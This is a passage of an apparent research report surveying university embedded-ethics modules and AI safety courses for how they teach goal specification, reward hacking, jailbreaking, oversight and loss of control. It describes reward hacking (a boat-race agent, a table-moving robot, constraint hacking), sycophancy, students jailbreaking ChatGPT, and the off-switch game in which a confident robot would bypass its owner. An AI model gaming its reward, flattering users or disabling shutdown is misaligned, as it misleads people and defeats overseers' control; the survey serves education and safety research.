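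In a bottom-up approach, the agent learns morality from examples. It might copy people's behavior, infer people's goals from their actions, or learn through RLHF. The designers have to choose whose examples to use, and the majority's behavior may outweigh everyone else's. The examples can also leave out rare situations. A self-driving car that learns from human drivers might never see how to respond to a deadly brake failure, and could extrapolate wrongly. Hu advises designers to begin with rules that almost everyone accepts, such as not killing people, and then to think hard about exceptions and train on as many unusual cases as possible.

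These lectures cover both questions in more depth than Harvard's module but are still mostly conceptual. Hu mentions that the first lecture used sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, as a case study. Real chatbots have this fault, so students discuss at least one failure of trained systems. The main cases in the second lecture are hypothetical.

### Reward hacking in Stanford's general AI course

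Stanford's course on the principles of AI also teaches goal specification to students who may never take reinforcement learning. Stanford Embedded Ethics summarizes the alignment part of its "AI & Society" lecture as "reward hacking, pluralism, scalable oversight". Pluralism probably refers to people's differing values, which would make it part of the interests question. In slides on the safety of AI agents, PEARLS Lab defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising highly capable systems at high volume.

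The summary mentions the three terms in a single point, so the class may have spent only a few minutes on them. The related assignment, on a language model's biases and social effects, doesn't cover them.

Two other ethics modules for the same course are much more detailed, but neither has an entry in Stanford's repository. *The AI Alignment Problem*, by Caldwell, Kwak and Rivera, covers reward hacking and negative side effects. Its example of reward hacking is a robot that was supposed to move a block to a target position on a table but learned to move the table instead. Its example of a side effect is a machine that splashes pedestrians as it rolls past, because its objective omits some parts of the environment.

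The module also includes an algorithm that US healthcare providers used to find patients who might benefit from more care. It used the cost of people's care to measure their need. Someone who is very ill but can't easily get treatment may have low costs, so the algorithm could rank that person too low. Both questions apply, because cost is an inaccurate proxy for need and the errors mainly affect people with poor access to care.

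Caldwell and colleagues also give a less fitting example of reward hacking, in which ChatGPT made up legal cases that a lawyer then submitted to a court. This could be reward hacking if the training had rewarded answers that merely looked helpful, but a model can also invent cases because it predicts plausible text and lacks the correct information. The robot is a clearer example because its shortcut satisfies a reward that someone wrote down.

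The lecture in *Aligning Reinforcement Learning Systems with Human Intent*, by Deng and Rivera, includes a video of a well-known 2016 experiment. Researchers wanted an agent to win a boat race and trained it to get as many points as possible, but it found a way to collect points without making progress in the race. Deng and Rivera point out that the agent did "exactly what it was told".

They then teach two possible remedies. One is constrained reinforcement learning, which separates safety requirements from the task:

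maximize the expected reward, subject to expected cost *i* ≤ *d*ᵢ for every constraint *i*

Each cost measures something the designers want to limit, and *d*ᵢ is the limit. In the ride-pricing example, the company could keep its reward for accepted rides but allow the agent to cancel no more than 5% of them. This would stop it from accepting and canceling all day. But the agent might learn to send cars so late that riders cancel instead, which wouldn't count toward the limit. Deng and Rivera call this "constraint hacking" and list it as a weakness of the method. A strength is that the constraints are explicit, so people can check them.

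The other remedy is RLHF. People judge examples of the agent's behavior, and their judgments train a reward model that scores the agent. This can capture requirements that are hard to write as rules, but the feedback varies in quality and is expensive to collect, and the agent can learn to exploit the reward model. For example, if reviewers at the ride company saw only how quickly the system accepted requests, they could approve of a policy that never picked anyone up. Students also consider who gives the feedback and whether those people are paid fairly, which raises the interests question.

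Not every Stanford module about objectives covers the intent question. In Stanford's *Encoding Human Values*, from the same course, students learn to identify and define the values in a design and to deal with conflicts between them. "Inclusion" on a platform, for example, could mean welcoming every topic or banning words that hurt vulnerable users. An algorithms lecture, Webber, in *Making Value Judgments*, raises a similar problem with driving routes:

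| Route | Time | Emissions reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal | 180 | 2 |
| I-5 Express | 135 | 1.5 |
| Eastern Valley | 160 | 2 |

Students need a function that combines the two columns, time and emissions saved, into one score. Eastern Valley beats Coastal because it is faster and saves as much. Compared with I-5 Express, it takes 25 units more time and saves 0.5 units more emissions, so it is better only if a unit of emissions is worth more than 50 units of time. The sorting algorithm will use whatever function it is given, so students have to decide what the function should be, which raises the interests question in a course that doesn't involve trained agents.

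### Carnegie Mellon and Virginia Tech

Carnegie Mellon's module for deep reinforcement learning has no set content on reward functions or reward hacking. Dabhi and Goel planned 13 five-minute student presentations, one for each research theme in the course, followed by 15 minutes of questions and discussion. Students find their own readings, so reward functions would come up only if a student chose to discuss them. The sample slides are about self-driving cars.

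Another Carnegie Mellon module in *10417/617 Intermediate Deep Learning* (Bao and Radhakrishnan) includes a reading on reinforcement learning and moral uncertainty. Students write at least 300 words on how to train an agent for a trolley problem, a dilemma in which any choice harms someone, and how to connect moral philosophy with machine ethics. They then discuss their answers in groups of five. The question assumes that training will give the agent whatever moral view its designers choose, so it is about interests rather than intent.

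These gaps may partly reflect who wrote the modules. Dean and Nourbakhsh explain in *Teaching Ethics by Teaching Ethics Pedagogy* that they had students write them because computing instructors lack the time and expertise. A specialist in reinforcement learning might have chosen other topics.

Virginia Tech's module is closer to present-day chatbots. Weichert, Dunlap and colleagues (*The AI Policy Module*, 2025) first tried it in a graduate machine learning course in fall 2024, so that version was an embedded ethics module. They admitted that it hadn't really connected ethics and policy to the course's technical content. They added an assignment to make that connection in the second version, but piloted that version in a standalone graduate course on computing ethics. The module now has three 75-minute lectures on the politics of technology, algorithmic bias, and regulation by governments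 and companies.

In the assignment, groups of two or three students choose either to align a model or to jailbreak one, which means getting it to produce output that its developers meant to prevent. Groups that choose alignment pick an ethical principle and adjust an unaligned model with rules or feedback until it follows the principle. All 18 groups chose jailbreaking, and 14 of them used ChatGPT. Some were surprised by how hard it was and others by how well their attempts worked.

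Afterward, each group proposed a policy to prevent the harm it had demonstrated. Many only wrote that the model shouldn't behave that way. Others suggested technical measures, such as a filter on the model's responses or training against similar attacks.

Students who jailbreak a chatbot see a trained system fail, but only because they deliberately work against its safeguards. In the boat race, nobody attacked the agent, and ordinary training on a faulty reward was enough to make it fail. The alignment option would have taught goal specification better, because students would have had to turn a principle into rules or feedback and then see what the model did. Weichert and colleagues think its difficulty probably put students off, and suggest providing a prepared notebook with an unaligned open-source model.

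They surveyed 44 students before the module and 30 after it. Average agreement changed significantly on six of 14 statements:

| Statement, shortened | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I worry about the ethical impact of current AI | 3.66 | 4.10 |
| The government regulates AI adequately | 2.41 | 2.67 |
| Government and companies should do more to protect users | 3.82 | 4.23 |
| Government and companies should do more to protect society | 3.95 | 4.33 |
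| I follow or will follow news about technology regulation | 3.11 | 3.67 |
| I can have a robust discussion about AI regulation | 3.50 | 3.80 |

Students' confidence in applying ethical principles or implementing policies in their own work did not change significantly, although the assignment was meant to help them turn principles into technical practice. They also became slightly more likely to think existing regulation was adequate while wanting more protection, which is hard to explain.

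The evidence is weak. There was no control group. Fourteen fewer students answered the second survey than the first, and those who didn't answer may have been less interested. The statistical test treated the average of the earlier answers as exact when comparing the later answers with it, which makes the changes look more certain than they are. None of the survey statements tested whether students could spot a badly specified objective.

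### What students see go wrong

In the following table, "partly" means that students touch on a question without working on it at length.

| Module | Interests question | Intent question | Failure of a trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto, recommender objectives | Yes | Yes | Facebook's feed, described |
| Harvard, reward functions, 2022 | Yes | Partly | None |
| Harvard, reward functions, later slides | Yes | Partly | None identified |
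| Stanford, value alignment | Yes | Yes | Sycophancy, discussed |
| Stanford, "AI & Society" | Partly | Partly | None in the summary |
| Stanford, Caldwell and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Table-moving robot, described |
| Stanford, Deng and Rivera | Partly | Yes | Boat-race agent, on video |
| Carnegie Mellon, deep reinforcement learning | Up to students | Up to students | None |
| Carnegie Mellon, deep learning | Yes | No | None |
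| Virginia Tech, AI policy | Yes | Partly | Chatbots that students jailbreak |

Of the 43 Stanford modules in the university's repository, one (2%) is mainly about goal specification. Adding the two unlisted modules would make it three of 45 (7%). The topic would still be uncommon, but the repository understates its share of what Stanford has taught. Harvard's repository may have similar omissions, since CS 182 had a lecture on value alignment that appears only as a comment in another module's entry.

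A video or a news story can convince students that reward hacking happens, but it doesn't test whether they can predict it, because the mistake in a reward function looks obvious once someone has pointed it out. Students would learn more about their ability to predict it by writing a reward function they thought was correct, training an agent on it and seeing what the agent did. None of these modules includes such an exercise.

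The closest is a Stanford assignment on sea level rise, which the tally counts under climate change. Students model a coastal city that can invest in infrastructure or save its money, then calculate its best decisions over 40 or 100 years with different discount factors (γ). A benefit worth 100 in 40 years counts as about 67 today if γ is 0.99 and about 13 if it is 0.95. According to Stanford Embedded Ethics, students see the city invest more when the future counts for more, then evaluate their choices against five ethical positions on the well-being of future generations.

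In that assignment, students change an objective and watch the model's behavior change as they expect. The lesson is about how much future people's interests should count. A similar exercise with a faulty reward could be used to teach the intent question. Students could do this in Stanford's reinforcement learning course, which has at least one assignment on deep reinforcement learning, according to Stanford Embedded Ethics.

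## Whether any module treats loss of control or catastrophic risk

Only one of the modules searched has students work on how people could keep control of an AI system that goes wrong, in a single homework question. None has a learning goal, reading, activity or assignment about AI causing catastrophic harm, though several universities teach these topics in standalone courses. Two Stanford assignments on climate change also teach much of the mathematics that a module on catastrophic AI risk would need.

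### The test and the search

A module counts as treating loss of control or catastrophic risk if a learning goal, reading, activity or assignment addresses people losing the ability to correct or stop an AI system, or AI causing catastrophic harm. A brief appearance, such as one item in a lecture summary, counts as a passing mention. A module about a catastrophe that AI didn't cause doesn't count.

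The search used seven terms, including the everyday words shutdown, deception and extinction. *Corrigibility* is an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. *Power-seeking* means gaining more resources or influence than a task requires. An *existential risk* threatens humanity's survival or long-term future, and a *superintelligence* is an AI system much smarter than people in practically every area.

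| Collection | Material searched | Search terms found |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's repository | Descriptions of all 43 entries | None |
| Stanford's general AI course, unlisted materials | Two alignment lectures and a 2025 assignment | None |
| Harvard | Full text of four entries from AI and robotics courses | None |
| Carnegie Mellon | Full text of the autonomous agents module | None |
| Toronto | Titles of the eight modules | None |
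| Bemidji State's list of evaluated modules | Titles | None |

A word search would miss the one module that meets the criterion, because that module contains none of the seven terms. It can also match irrelevant modules, such as Toronto's module on humanlike chatbots, which is about a product deceiving customers, not about deception of the people overseeing an AI system. The likeliest candidates therefore need to be read in full. For the University of Toronto and Bemidji State University lists, the search covered only titles, so it may have missed relevant activities. The results apply only to the materials in the table, and Harvard has published many more than the four entries considered here.

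### The nearest candidates

| Module | Closest material | Loss of control | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon, autonomous agents | How a person can step in when a weapon malfunctions | Passes | Up to students |
| Harvard, lethal autonomous weapons | How much human control to keep | Borderline | Does not pass |
| Stanford, "AI & Society" | Scalable oversight and preventing accidents | Passing mention | Does not pass |
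| Stanford, safe exploration | Limits on what an agent tries during training | Does not pass | Does not pass |
| Stanford, Ariane 5 and Therac-25 | Software faults that destroyed a rocket and killed patients | Does not pass (no AI) | Does not pass |
| Stanford, sea level rise | Decisions about a flood that ends a city | Does not pass | Does not pass (AI is not the cause) |
| Stanford, climate change and risk | Decisions about unlikely disasters | Does not pass | Does not pass (AI is not the cause) |

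Two of the four Harvard entries, by Wells and Pope, are less related to loss of control or catastrophic risk. Their case studies cover algorithms that help officials make decisions about families and criminal defendants. Wells's session ended by raising the option of not building such a system, which is a choice people make while they still have full control.

### Autonomous weapons and autonomous agents

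A lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. *The Ethics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Grant, 2020) describes a module for Harvard's undergraduate course on autonomous robots. Students considered whether using these weapons in combat is morally acceptable. In small groups, they used what they had learned about robots to predict the benefits and risks. They then discussed whether leaving the decision to kill to a machine is an affront to human dignity, even if it saves lives, and whether technologists should pledge not to help build such weapons.

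Grant wrote that the module also encourages students to think about how much human control to keep. One of the learning goals is to distinguish different meanings of "autonomous". The module is still only a borderline example of teaching about loss of control, because a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon has chosen to give up some control and may be able to withdraw the weapon the next day. Loss of control begins when people want control back and can't get it. None of the six steps in the class agenda covers that situation, although students may have raised it when they listed the risks.

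The assigned video could also affect the verdict, because a reading or video alone is enough for a module to qualify. According to Grant, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in the video that the technology already exists and that people should do whatever they can to prevent its use, and the defense analyst Paul Scharre replies that Russell's scenarios are unrealistic. But Bemidji State University's *The Ethics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022) reports that in December 2021 the link led to a 37-minute lecture, mostly on the history of autonomous weapons, followed by questions. It is therefore unclear what Harvard's students watched. The Bemidji evaluation recommends two articles that would supply the missing debate.

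The weapons module may have run only once, since Grant's entry lists a single semester. *Robots and work* (Vredenburgh) documents the course's module from the two previous years, in which students discussed what makes work valuable and redesigned a workplace to include robots. By 2025, Harvard's robotics students were discussing automation and jobs again. But in an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2025), Demirtas, who teaches some of the modules, included autonomous weapons among the technologies that raise ethical questions.

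The module that treats loss of control or catastrophic risk is CMU's *15-482 Autonomous Agents*, which has eight homework questions and an 80-minute class. One question is about a weapon that can operate without explicit human instructions. Students consider what might make it act inappropriately and how to include a person in its operation to respond when it malfunctions or crashes.

A stop button alone would not ensure human control of the weapon. If the weapon fires two seconds after it identifies a target, and a supervisor needs ten seconds to notice a mistake, the supervisor would press the button too late to prevent the first shot. The designers could require approval for every shot, but a supervisor with hundreds of requests an hour might approve them without looking. If the radio link fails, the stop signal may never arrive, so the weapon would need to hold its fire whenever it lost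 contact. Students could work all of this out from the homework question.

The question covers only the simpler kind of loss of control, because a weapon that has crashed doesn't try to avoid being stopped.

In class, five groups write codes of ethics for different companies. Four groups get Tesla's self-driving cars, Northrop Grumman's autonomous weapons, the Apple Watch and Amazon's Alexa. The fifth gets DeepMind's research on artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. That group might discuss catastrophic risk, but the instructions don't direct it to. In another homework question, about the pressure to move fast, students respond to the self-driving car engineer Anthony Levandowski, who argued that people whose job is to advance technology can't make safety their top concern.

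It is uncertain whether any students have done this homework. The module came from the Carnegie Mellon University project in which students designed lessons for other courses. Its plan describes surveys before and after the module but includes no survey results.

### Oversight and safe exploration at Stanford

Stanford's *CS221* (2025) schedule marks the "AI & Society" lecture as new in November 2025. The lecture's summary lists scalable oversight (supervising very capable systems), which is closely related to loss of control because people can't reliably correct a system if they can't judge what it is doing. The summary only names the topic, so this counts as a passing mention. It also mentions preventing accidents but doesn't describe their scale.

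An assignment from the same term has a problem on safe exploration, which Stanford presents as an important question in AI safety. An agent in training sometimes has to try random actions to find out what works. In one common method, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. If ε is 0.1 and a car makes ten decisions a second, it acts randomly about once a second. Random actions are harmless in a simulator but could kill someone on a real street.

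Students train a simulated car to climb a hill. They first remove its speed limit and explain why its learned behavior hardly changes. They then block any action that would bring the car to an unsafe speed and compare the results. Finally, they design two ways for a self-driving car to learn on residential streets, including the rewards and the rules for exploring, and explain how each design could cause or reduce harm.

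This lesson is about control but doesn't cover loss of control, because the designers choose the limits and the car cannot get around them. The harm is also on the scale of a traffic accident rather than a catastrophe. Two earlier lectures for the course, by Caldwell and colleagues and by Deng and Rivera, cover reward hacking and related problems but not shutdown or catastrophe. Caldwell and colleagues do link to optional further reading on the Alignment Forum, a site where AI safety researchers publish their work.

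### Software failures

In the first assignment of Stanford's introductory systems course, students learn about overflow, which happens when a number is too large for the space a program has set aside for it. A signed 8-bit number can only go up to 127, and adding 1 to 127 typically gives −128. Students write code that stops at the maximum instead, then study how an overflow caused the expensive failure of an Ariane 5 rocket launch. In the last lab, they discuss the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients lethal doses because of a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first.

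Neither case involves AI, so neither passes. They also differ from the failures that worry safety researchers because once engineers had found the fault, they could rewrite the code, and the machine did nothing to stop them. The cases do teach that a program can work in ordinary conditions and still kill people in rare ones, which students would need to understand before studying larger risks.

### Catastrophe in Stanford's climate assignments

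An earlier version of the safe exploration assignment ended with a problem on sea level rise, and the entry for it is still in the repository. The problem treats a city government as the agent in a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choices between actions whose results are partly random.

In the Stanford model, the city makes a choice every ten years. It can invest, which costs $2 million and adds 3 units to its flood defenses, or wait, which adds $2 million to its budget. The sea then rises by 1, 2 or 3 centimeters, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. If the sea rises above the defenses, the city floods, takes a large loss and makes no more decisions.

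Suppose the defenses start at 13 centimeters and only the planners' time horizon changes. Over 40 years, the sea can rise at most 12 centimeters, so the best plan is never to invest. Over 100 years, it will rise about 20 centimeters on average and could rise 30. A city that never invested would almost certainly flood, and complete safety would require investing in six of the ten decades.

The discount factor, γ, has a similar effect, since a reward that arrives after *n* steps counts for only γ*ⁿ* of its full value:

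| Discount factor | Weight after 40 years | Weight after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, applied every year | 67% | 37% |
| 0.90, applied every year | 1.5% | 0.003% |
| 0.99, applied every ten years | 96% | 90% |
| 0.90, applied every ten years | 66% | 35% |

If a disaster in 40 years has a 10% chance of happening and would cost 1,000, the expected loss is 100. Suppose preventing it would cost 20 now. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, the expected loss counts as 67 today, so prevention is worthwhile. With a factor of 0.90, it counts as only 1.5, so the best policy is to let the risk stand, even for someone who accepts that the danger is real.

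The length of a step matters as much as the discount factor. Stanford's model moves ten years at a time, so a factor of 0.90 per step would leave 66% of the weight after 40 years, rather than the 1.5% that yearly steps would leave. The repository entry could also confuse readers because it associates a *smaller* discount factor with more investment. In the usual notation, a smaller factor means less concern for the future, so "factor" here probably means "rate".

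Students next plan for Tampa, Florida, where hurricanes can flood the city at any time. They compare a model that discounts future rewards with one that doesn't. The discounted model also rewards the city for its budget at every step, while the other does so only at the end. The instructions describe the discount factor as the only difference, but the city's behavior could differ partly because the discounted model rewards it for holding money early on.

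According to the instructions, Tampa's sea level may rise by as much as 200 centimeters in a century, but the model allows a rise of at most 30. A policy that is optimal in the model could therefore leave the real city underwater.

In the last part, students see what happens when planners underestimate a catastrophe. After a small hurricane floods the outskirts of Tampa, the city council uses the cost of that flood, $10 million, as the cost of losing the whole city. Students then change the figure to $10 billion and look at how the old policy performs. (The instructions describe this as two orders of magnitude, but it is three.) An invented example shows the effect:

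| Policy | Chance of flood | Budget if no flood | Expected result, $10 million flood | Expected result, $10 billion flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save money | 5% | $20 million | $18.5 million | −$481 million |
| Build defenses | 0.1% | $8 million | $8.0 million | −$2.0 million |

Saving money looks more than twice as good with the low estimate, but disastrous with the high one. Because the cost of a flood is part of the reward function, this also teaches goal specification. Students see an agent correctly maximize its reward and endanger a city because one number was wrong.

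A teacher could adapt the problem to catastrophic AI risk by replacing the sea level with the capability of AI systems, the defenses with safeguards, and the flood with a permanent loss of control. The model already treats the catastrophe as final, since the decisions end once the city floods. The one major change would be to let the threat respond to the defenses, because a capable AI system, unlike the sea, might look for a way around them.

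Stanford's probability course has an assignment on another part of the problem, how much weight to give an unlikely disaster. The Stanford lecture slides compare two careers. A jazz musician's career has a value of 9 and a 30% chance of success, and a band teacher's has a value of 3 and a 90% chance. Both have an expected value of 2.7 (the slides mistakenly give 3.6), but many people would prefer the safer one. *Risk-weighted expected utility*, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, allows for that preference. For a choice with two possible outcomes:

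value = worse outcome + *r*(*p*) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here *p* is the probability of the better outcome and *r* represents the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use *r*(*p*) = *p*². For that person, if failure is worth 0, the musician's career is worth 0.3² × 9 = 0.81 and the teacher's is worth 0.9² × 3 = 2.43.

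A 1% chance of losing 1,000 has an expected value of −10, so someone who goes by expected value would not pay 15 to remove the risk. Under the same formula as before, the cautious person values the risk at −1,000 + 0.99² × 1,000 = −19.9 and would pay. In the assignment, students consider whether people owe future generations this much caution when making decisions on their behalf. The same question applies to any technology with a small chance of a very large harm.

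### Standalone courses

Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), a graduate course on AI safety taught by Boaz Barak, had 13 lectures. One covered recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI. Another covered scheming, reward hacking and deception, with an experiment planned to show how impossible tasks or conflicting objectives can lead a model to lie. Autonomous weapons, which are the subject of an entire embedded module at Harvard, were one of three topics in a session on military uses and surveillance.

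Harvard (2025) listed 65 students in the course evaluation, far fewer than the average of about 1,500 a year that Harvard's embedded program reached up to 2023.

In Niekum's full course on alignment at the University of Massachusetts, only four of the 24 teaching sessions cover corrigibility, AI risks, deception and scalable oversight. The corrigibility session comes in the sixth week, after classes on reward hacking and on how a system can infer people's goals from their behavior.

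Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* deals with loss of control most directly. Its description includes the objection that an operator would just modify or shut down an AI system that misbehaved. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), a paper on the course's list, uses simple mathematics to show when a machine would have a reason to allow that.

Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. The robot can also propose the action and wait, so that the owner can allow it if it is good or switch the robot off if it is bad. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so a robot with the same goals as its owner will not disable its off switch.

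This result depends on the robot's uncertainty. If the robot were sure that the action was worth +10, it would gain nothing by waiting, and even a small disadvantage to waiting would be a reason to bypass the owner. The result also depends on the owner's judgment. If the owner made the wrong choice 40% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2, no more than acting immediately. Students who can calculate an expected value could work through the example in one class.

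Stanford's course description also lists topics the course leaves out, including bias in AI products, conflicts between people's preferences, and deliberate misuse. Embedded modules commonly cover the first two, and the course omits much of what the modules teach. The modules probably don't cover the off switch, which the course does.

Ethics courses can include these topics too. MIT's *Bridging philosophy and AI to explore computing ethics* describes a standalone course that opened with the question of whether AI poses an existential risk to humanity. Stanford (2024) scheduled a class on supervising advanced AI for the end of its introductory AI safety course. Five of the seven search terms appear in the descriptions of these standalone courses, if "shut it down" counts as shutdown. Because the terms can find these topics where teachers cover them, their absence from the repository materials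 is stronger evidence that those materials omit the topics.

A course with "AI safety" in its title doesn't necessarily cover loss of control or catastrophic risk. Princeton's *COS 598A*, a seminar built around debates, concentrates on the risks of current AI systems and whether existing safeguards are sufficient. In *Beyond Prompting*, Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) reviewed nine examples of AI safety education, six from around the world and three from Japan, which they describe as illustrative, not exhaustive. All nine are courses, longer programs or series of workshops and seminars, not embedded ethics modules, but the review was not designed to find modules.

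Tan and colleagues rated how much practical technical work each example included, not whether it covered loss of control or catastrophe. They emphasize the risks of false or unreliable output, bias, and attacks that make a model ignore its instructions. Their own seven-week course in Japan includes a guest talk on corrigibility. Of the 35 students enrolled, 19 answered a survey at the end, and 16 of those felt they had at least somewhat achieved the goal for ethics and safety reasoning. The question was too general to show what students had learned about corrigibility.

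Some students encounter these topics in technical courses without "ethics" or "safety" in the title. The PEARLS Lab lecture on agent safety, part of a 2026 course on deep reinforcement learning, covers methods for supervising a system whose work is too difficult for people to check. For example, a model can criticize its own answers, or two copies can debate while a person rewards the more useful arguments. The lecture is about as long as an embedded ethics module and fits its host course just as closely, but a survey of ethics repositories would miss it because it is ordinary course content.

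## Why the safety topics are rare

No published study seems to have asked the people who write embedded ethics modules why they leave out loss of control and catastrophic AI risk, or why few of them cover goal specification. The closest source is the comments in Harvard's repository entries, where authors sometimes explain how they chose a topic. Seven explanations are plausible, and each implies a different pattern in where the topics should appear. An explanation is documented if authors or instructors have given it as a reason, and inferred if it only fits the pattern.

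### Fit with the course

Safety topics may be rare because a module has to start from what its host course teaches. Goal specification fits this explanation, since it appears almost only in courses on reinforcement learning and other kinds of AI. Harvard's module on reward functions and Stanford's listed lectures on value alignment are both in reinforcement learning courses, and Toronto's recommender module follows lessons on predicting film ratings.

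Published accounts support this explanation. Donohue chose reward functions for Harvard's module because they are distinctive to reinforcement learning, and Goetze described how hard it was to find an ethical issue connected to compilers. Instructors outside these programs report the same difficulty. In *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses*, Smith, Payne and colleagues (2023) surveyed 138 people who teach computing in higher education, over 90% of them in the US, and 51% agreed that some computing topics have no ethical component. One algorithms instructor who was passionate about ethics couldn't think of an issue that suited the course, but would have included ethics in a machine learning course, where the connection is obvious.

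How well a topic fits a course's technical material doesn't explain why safety topics are rare in AI courses. Of the 14 Stanford entries from such courses, 13 are mainly about something other than goal specification, although the courses covered the relevant technical material. Fit also depends on how hard someone has looked for a connection, as a recent proposal for theory courses illustrates.

### Rice's theorem and claims of verified alignment

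Dougherty suggests that instructors who have just proved Rice's theorem spend 10 to 15 minutes on its implications. Students would look for current products whose claims, taken literally, contradict the theorem. Dougherty's examples include automated content moderation, automated code review and verification of "aligned" behavior in AI systems.

H. G. Rice published the theorem in 1953. It is about *semantic* properties, which concern what a program does rather than how its code is written. For example, "never sends a launch command" is a semantic property, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property.

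Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever send a launch command. For any program P and any input, we can write a program Q that runs P on that input with P's output blocked, then sends a launch command. Q sends the command only if P finishes, so checking Q would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program (the undecidability of the halting problem), so such a checker can't exist. The same reasoning rules out a perfect checker for "aligned" behavior, as long as the definition of alignment depends only on what a program does, and some programs meet it while others don't.

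Dougherty concludes that the guarantees of such verification systems "can never be total". This is right about a checker that must handle every program, but too strong as a claim about any particular AI system. Engineers could put a filter that deletes every launch command between an AI system and the launch equipment. If all the system's messages have to pass through the filter, the engineers can prove that no launch command will get out, whatever the AI does. A checker can also be right every time it gives a verdict if it may sometimes answer "don't know".

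Some systems are also simpler than the programs covered by Rice's theorem. A chatbot that accepts at most 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, and limits the length of its replies, has a finite number of possible conversations. Nobody could test them all, since there are about 10<sup>4,699</sup> possible prompts of the maximum length, but the obstacle is the amount of work, not Rice's theorem. An agent that writes and runs its own programs is harder to verify, because predicting its behavior could mean predicting what almost any program will do.

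A proof's value also depends on the property it proves. Someone has to define "aligned" before anyone can check whether a system is aligned, which is the problem of goal specification again.

A class that discussed all this would be learning about AI safety in a theory of computation course, where it shouldn't appear according to the fit explanation. The example is still only a proposal. Dougherty found no published ethics lesson built on Rice's theorem, and acknowledges that the paper's position is supported by argument rather than data.

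### Time and expertise

In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 42 instructors had left ethics out of the course they described and 76 had included it. The 42 gave six kinds of reasons:

- they preferred to leave ethics to other courses or departments
- other topics had priority
- the course content seemed unrelated to ethics
- they didn't control the curriculum
- they lacked time, incentives or encouragement
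- ethics would distract students from core concepts

Only 40% of the 42 said that a specific barrier had prevented them from including ethics. Among all participants, 68% agreed that including ethics takes a substantial amount of an instructor's time.

Lack of confidence was not a significant barrier in the 2023 survey. Two-thirds of participants felt able to include ethics in their teaching, and only 15% did not. By contrast, Doore and colleagues report that Greer and Wolf interviewed department chairs and faculty in 2020 and found that instructors often omitted ethics because they lacked expertise, time or suitable materials. The results may differ because the survey invitations mentioned ethics, so instructors who felt unprepared to teach it may have ignored them. Confident teachers may also teach ethics badly, and one survey participant feared that untrained colleagues would.

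In the survey, instructors who included ethics were more likely than those who didn't to have a professional community to discuss it with. This was the only factor that differed significantly between the two groups. The association was moderate (a Cramér's V of 0.376, on a scale from 0 to 1), and causation could run either way, since teaching ethics is also a way to meet people who care about it.

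These barriers are well documented, but they apply to ethics in general. An instructor with no time for a module on loss of control also has no time for one on fairness, so the barriers would reduce the number of modules without changing the mix of topics. Dougherty makes a similar point about theory courses, noting that machine learning and software engineering courses are also crowded but still include ethics. The barriers should also matter least at Harvard, Stanford and Toronto, where philosophers or other specialists help develop the lessons.

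Safety modules may take more work to prepare, which could make instructors with little time less likely to teach them. Among surveyed instructors who included ethics, 55% named online resources as the most helpful kind. An instructor can download a fairness module in minutes but would have to write most of a module on loss of control from scratch. The topics that programs published first may therefore have stayed more common because their modules were easy to reuse. This is an inference, since the survey didn't cover specific ethics topics.

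### Student agency

Aadarsh Padiyath, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, reviewed research on how undergraduates respond to ethics lessons in technical computing courses. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *First-Paper Friday* (2024), this was a realist review, which looks for theories of why something works, for whom and in what circumstances. Padiyath identified four theories of student acceptance and refined them using 13 reports. According to Dougherty, the review found that students resist lessons about situations they feel they can't affect.

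*Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (Padiyath, Guzdial and Ericson, 2025) summarizes related research that found many students expect to have almost no influence at work and worry that they would be fired for raising ethical concerns. The research also found that they become more receptive once they realize that their own technical decisions already involve values.

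Doore and colleagues warn that students may stop participating when a problem seems too large for any individual to fix, or when global companies seem to determine the outcome. Teachers who have noticed this would choose problems that students could solve with a different design, and most of the modules at Toronto, Harvard and Stanford do give students such a choice. Catastrophic AI risk looks much less promising as a topic because both of the warnings apply to it. Asking students for ideas would probably not bring the topic in either. Jarzemsky, Paup and Fiesler (2023), in *This Applies to the Real World*, held focus groups with students and built a bank of assignment ideas from the technology controversies that had affected the participants most. Such a list is unlikely to include a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

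Teachers' wish to make students feel capable can't explain why goal specification is rare, though, because a student who writes a reward function has complete control over it. Teachers also don't avoid every large problem. Two Stanford entries are about climate change, and one makes the problem manageable by putting students in charge of a single model city. A teacher could treat loss of control the same way, for example by having students decide how long a weapon should wait for human approval.

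Teaching may also be able to reduce students' sense of powerlessness. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) reports a survey with 474 respondents in its main sample. Respondents with more ethics training felt more able to act on ethical concerns and more confident that computing organizations would respond. But people who already felt that way may have sought out more training. In the published comments, no module author cites student powerlessness as a reason for leaving out a safety topic, so this explanation is inferred.

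### Curriculum guidelines

Departments may teach what official bodies tell them to teach. Doore and colleagues report that faculty interviewed by Greer and Wolf often cited accreditors and national academies to justify not spending more on training instructors in ethics. If guidelines have this much influence, we would expect modules to leave out topics that are missing from the guidelines.

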